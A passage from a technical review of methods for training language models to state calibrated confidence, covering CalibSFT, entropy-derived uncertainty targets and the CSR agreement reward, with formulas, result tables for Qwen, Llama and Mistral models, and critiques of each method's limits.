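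They make this exact for a model that chooses among a fixed list of confidence values. If πᵢ is the probability of writing value i, uᵢ is the expected reward for it and J is the average reward, then the training signal for that value's logit is

∂J / ∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Suppose the true chance of being right is 30%, and the model writes "95%" in 99% of its attempts and "30%" in the other 1%. Under a Brier penalty, the signal favouring "30%" is about 0.004. If the model wrote the two values equally often, it would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

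Their method, CalibSFT, adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to make the model use the whole scale. The model answers each training question 50 times. If q is the share of those answers that are right, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target for each answer is

c* = ½q + ½z

When 70% of the answers are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.85 and each wrong one gets 0.35, so the average target across all the answers is 0.70. The procedure then selects the same number of examples for each target value. It trains the model's stated confidence on all the answers, but trains its reasoning only on the right ones so that it doesn't learn to imitate bad solutions.

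The targets are correct on average for each question, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a model that could recognise a right answer with certainty would still learn to state 85% confidence. Used alone, CalibSFT made Qwen3-8B severely underconfident on easy mathematics. On GSM8K, where about 95% of the answers were right, the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. On questions outside mathematics, the average AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

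Reinforcement learning fixed both problems. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, with and without the preparatory stage, and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions. They measured the model's confidence in three ways.

| How they read the confidence | Preparation | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | Other questions: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
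| Stated number | None | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| | CalibSFT | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Probabilities of the first confidence digit | None | 0.836 | 0.150 | 0.697 | 0.305 |
| | CalibSFT | 0.877 | 0.101 | 0.715 | 0.193 |
| Average stated number in the majority group | None | 0.854 | 0.176 | 0.708 | 0.305 |
| | CalibSFT | 0.876 | 0.097 | 0.725 | 0.182 |

CalibSFT improved every measure in the table. The second reading, which Wang and colleagues call "token probability", averages the digits the model might have written as its confidence, weighted by their probabilities. The third, which they call "self-consistency", samples several answers, takes the most common one and averages the confidence stated with it. Both still depend on trained confidence, whereas those terms usually describe inferred confidence. The results show that the improvement holds across different ways of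 reading trained confidence, but they don't show that answer probabilities or agreement became better estimates.

The third reading is still a useful combination because it uses voting to choose the answer and trained confidence to score it. After CalibSFT, voting raised accuracy on mathematics from 67% to 72%, and AUROC rose slightly. Voting changed some of the answers, so the two AUROC values are for different sets of answers.

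CalibSFT also lowered the average ECE and raised the average AUROC with four other confidence rewards. On questions outside mathematics, the five ECEs fell from between 0.24 and 0.48 to between 0.17 and 0.19, which is still a large error. The gain matters most when a user needs a guarantee. Wang and colleagues used graded questions to set a cutoff that would, with 95% confidence, keep errors below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10% on mathematics, the model could answer 31% of the questions when trained by RLCR alone and 63% when trained with CalibSFT first. On other questions, with a limit of 20%, it could answer none with RLCR alone and 20% with CalibSFT first.

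Fine-tuning in the extra stage took only 8.8 GPU-hours, but generating the 50 answers per question took another 147, more than the reinforcement learning itself. Generating ten answers per question instead took 32 GPU-hours, and developers can reuse the answers for other training runs on the same model.

### Agreement as a training target

Training can also teach a model to report how much its answers would agree if it were sampled repeatedly, so a user can get this estimate from a single reply. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B Instruct in three stages.

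1. They sampled several answers to each training question and converted each answer into a vector. From the similarities between the vectors they built a matrix, scaled so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to one, and computed the entropy −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ. If answers are either identical or completely different in meaning, this equals semantic entropy. With a split of seven to three, for instance, the eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.3. Partly similar answers give values in between.
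2. They used graded answers to fit a Platt scaling, which turned each entropy into a probability of error.
3. They trained the model by reinforcement learning to reason about an answer it had already given and then state a probability of error u. The reward was 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|), where t is the target from stage 2.

The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule for right-or-wrong outcomes, but the target here is a probability, so any report within 0.05 of it gets the highest reward.

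The comparison used the same model trained with a Brier reward on graded answers. Both versions trained on trivia and search queries.

| Training | Trivia and search queries: ECE | AUROC | Grade-school mathematics: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward on graded answers | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Calibrated entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

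The entropy target gave much better calibration, while the Brier reward ranked answers slightly better. One reason may be that a grade of 0 or 1 is a noisy signal of a probability, whereas the entropy target summarises several answers. The Brier reward is proper, so its worse calibration must come from difficulty in learning or from overfitting. The entropy target's excellent ECE on mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because the model's average confidence happened to suit the new questions. Its AUROC was no better than with the Brier reward, so it was no better at picking out errors. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model.

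Training on this target passes on the flaws of using agreement to measure uncertainty. The target depends only on the question, so a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question get the same probability of error. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0, and training teaches the model to report its lowest probability of error. Platt scaling corrects only the average, so if 25% of unanimous answers are wrong, as Ma and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the best it can do is assign 0.25 to all of them. A question also gets a high probability of error if it is ambiguous and has two good answers, or if a program has grouped its answers wrongly.

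The trained model might still do better than its targets if it learns from the wording of the answer, but the reward does not encourage this. Training on agreement rewards the model for following consistency, which Yax and colleagues found even estimators trained on accuracy tend to do on unfamiliar questions.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of target using the same mathematics training questions. Their mixture of success rate and correctness gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for a target based on token probability and 0.58 for one based on agreement. The agreement target could probably do better than this, because that version was trained only on right answers and for half as many steps, and it counted two responses as agreeing only if their vectors were almost identical.

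### Rewarding agreement on right answers only

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, change the model's answers so that agreement becomes a better sign of truth. Their method, CSR, does not ask the model to state any confidence. For each question, the model writes eight answers. If Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the share of the other seven that agree with it, the reward is

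R = Q + λ[Qa + (1 − Q)(1 − a)]

A right answer therefore earns more when the others agree with it, and a wrong answer earns more when they don't. Suppose six of the eight answers wrongly name Almaty and two name Astana. Each "Almaty" agrees with five of the other seven answers and earns 0.29λ. If the six wrong answers named six different cities, each would earn λ. Training thus discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer, which is the error that semantic entropy fails to detect.

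After training, Yu and colleagues sample several answers and compute confidence as exp(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy of those answers. The table gives the average ECE and AUROC over four sets of factual questions. The scores for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt, another reinforcement learning method, are based on the model's stated confidence, while the rest are based on agreement among sampled answers.

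| Training | Llama: ECE / AUROC | Qwen: ECE / AUROC | Mistral: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| Correctness reward | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| RLCR | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 / 0.777 | 0.122 / 0.760 | 0.133 / 0.802 |
| CSR | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

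The fairest comparison is with the correctness reward, because both rows use agreement. CSR lowered the ECE by 0.08 to 0.15 and raised the AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09. Its lead over RLCR and Rewarding Doubt is harder to interpret, because CSR needs several answers to every question when the model is in use, while the other two need only one stated number.

On hard questions, the reward could also favour varied wrong answers over rare right ones, because Yu and colleagues increase λ during training until the agreement term outweighs correctness. In the example above, each "Astana" agrees with only one of the other seven answers and earns 1 + 0.14λ. Six scattered wrong answers would earn λ each, which is more if λ is above about 1.17. All three models were slightly less accurate on the training dataset with CSR than with the correctness reward (27% against 31% for Llama), which is consistent with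 such an effect but has other possible explanations.

CSR does not copy confident errors from its training data, because the grades identify them and the reward penalises them. But if the model gives the same wrong answer to a new question every time, the converted confidence is still 100%. The model has learned to vary its wrong answers, but a user who sees only one answer cannot see that variation, and the answer may still sound certain.
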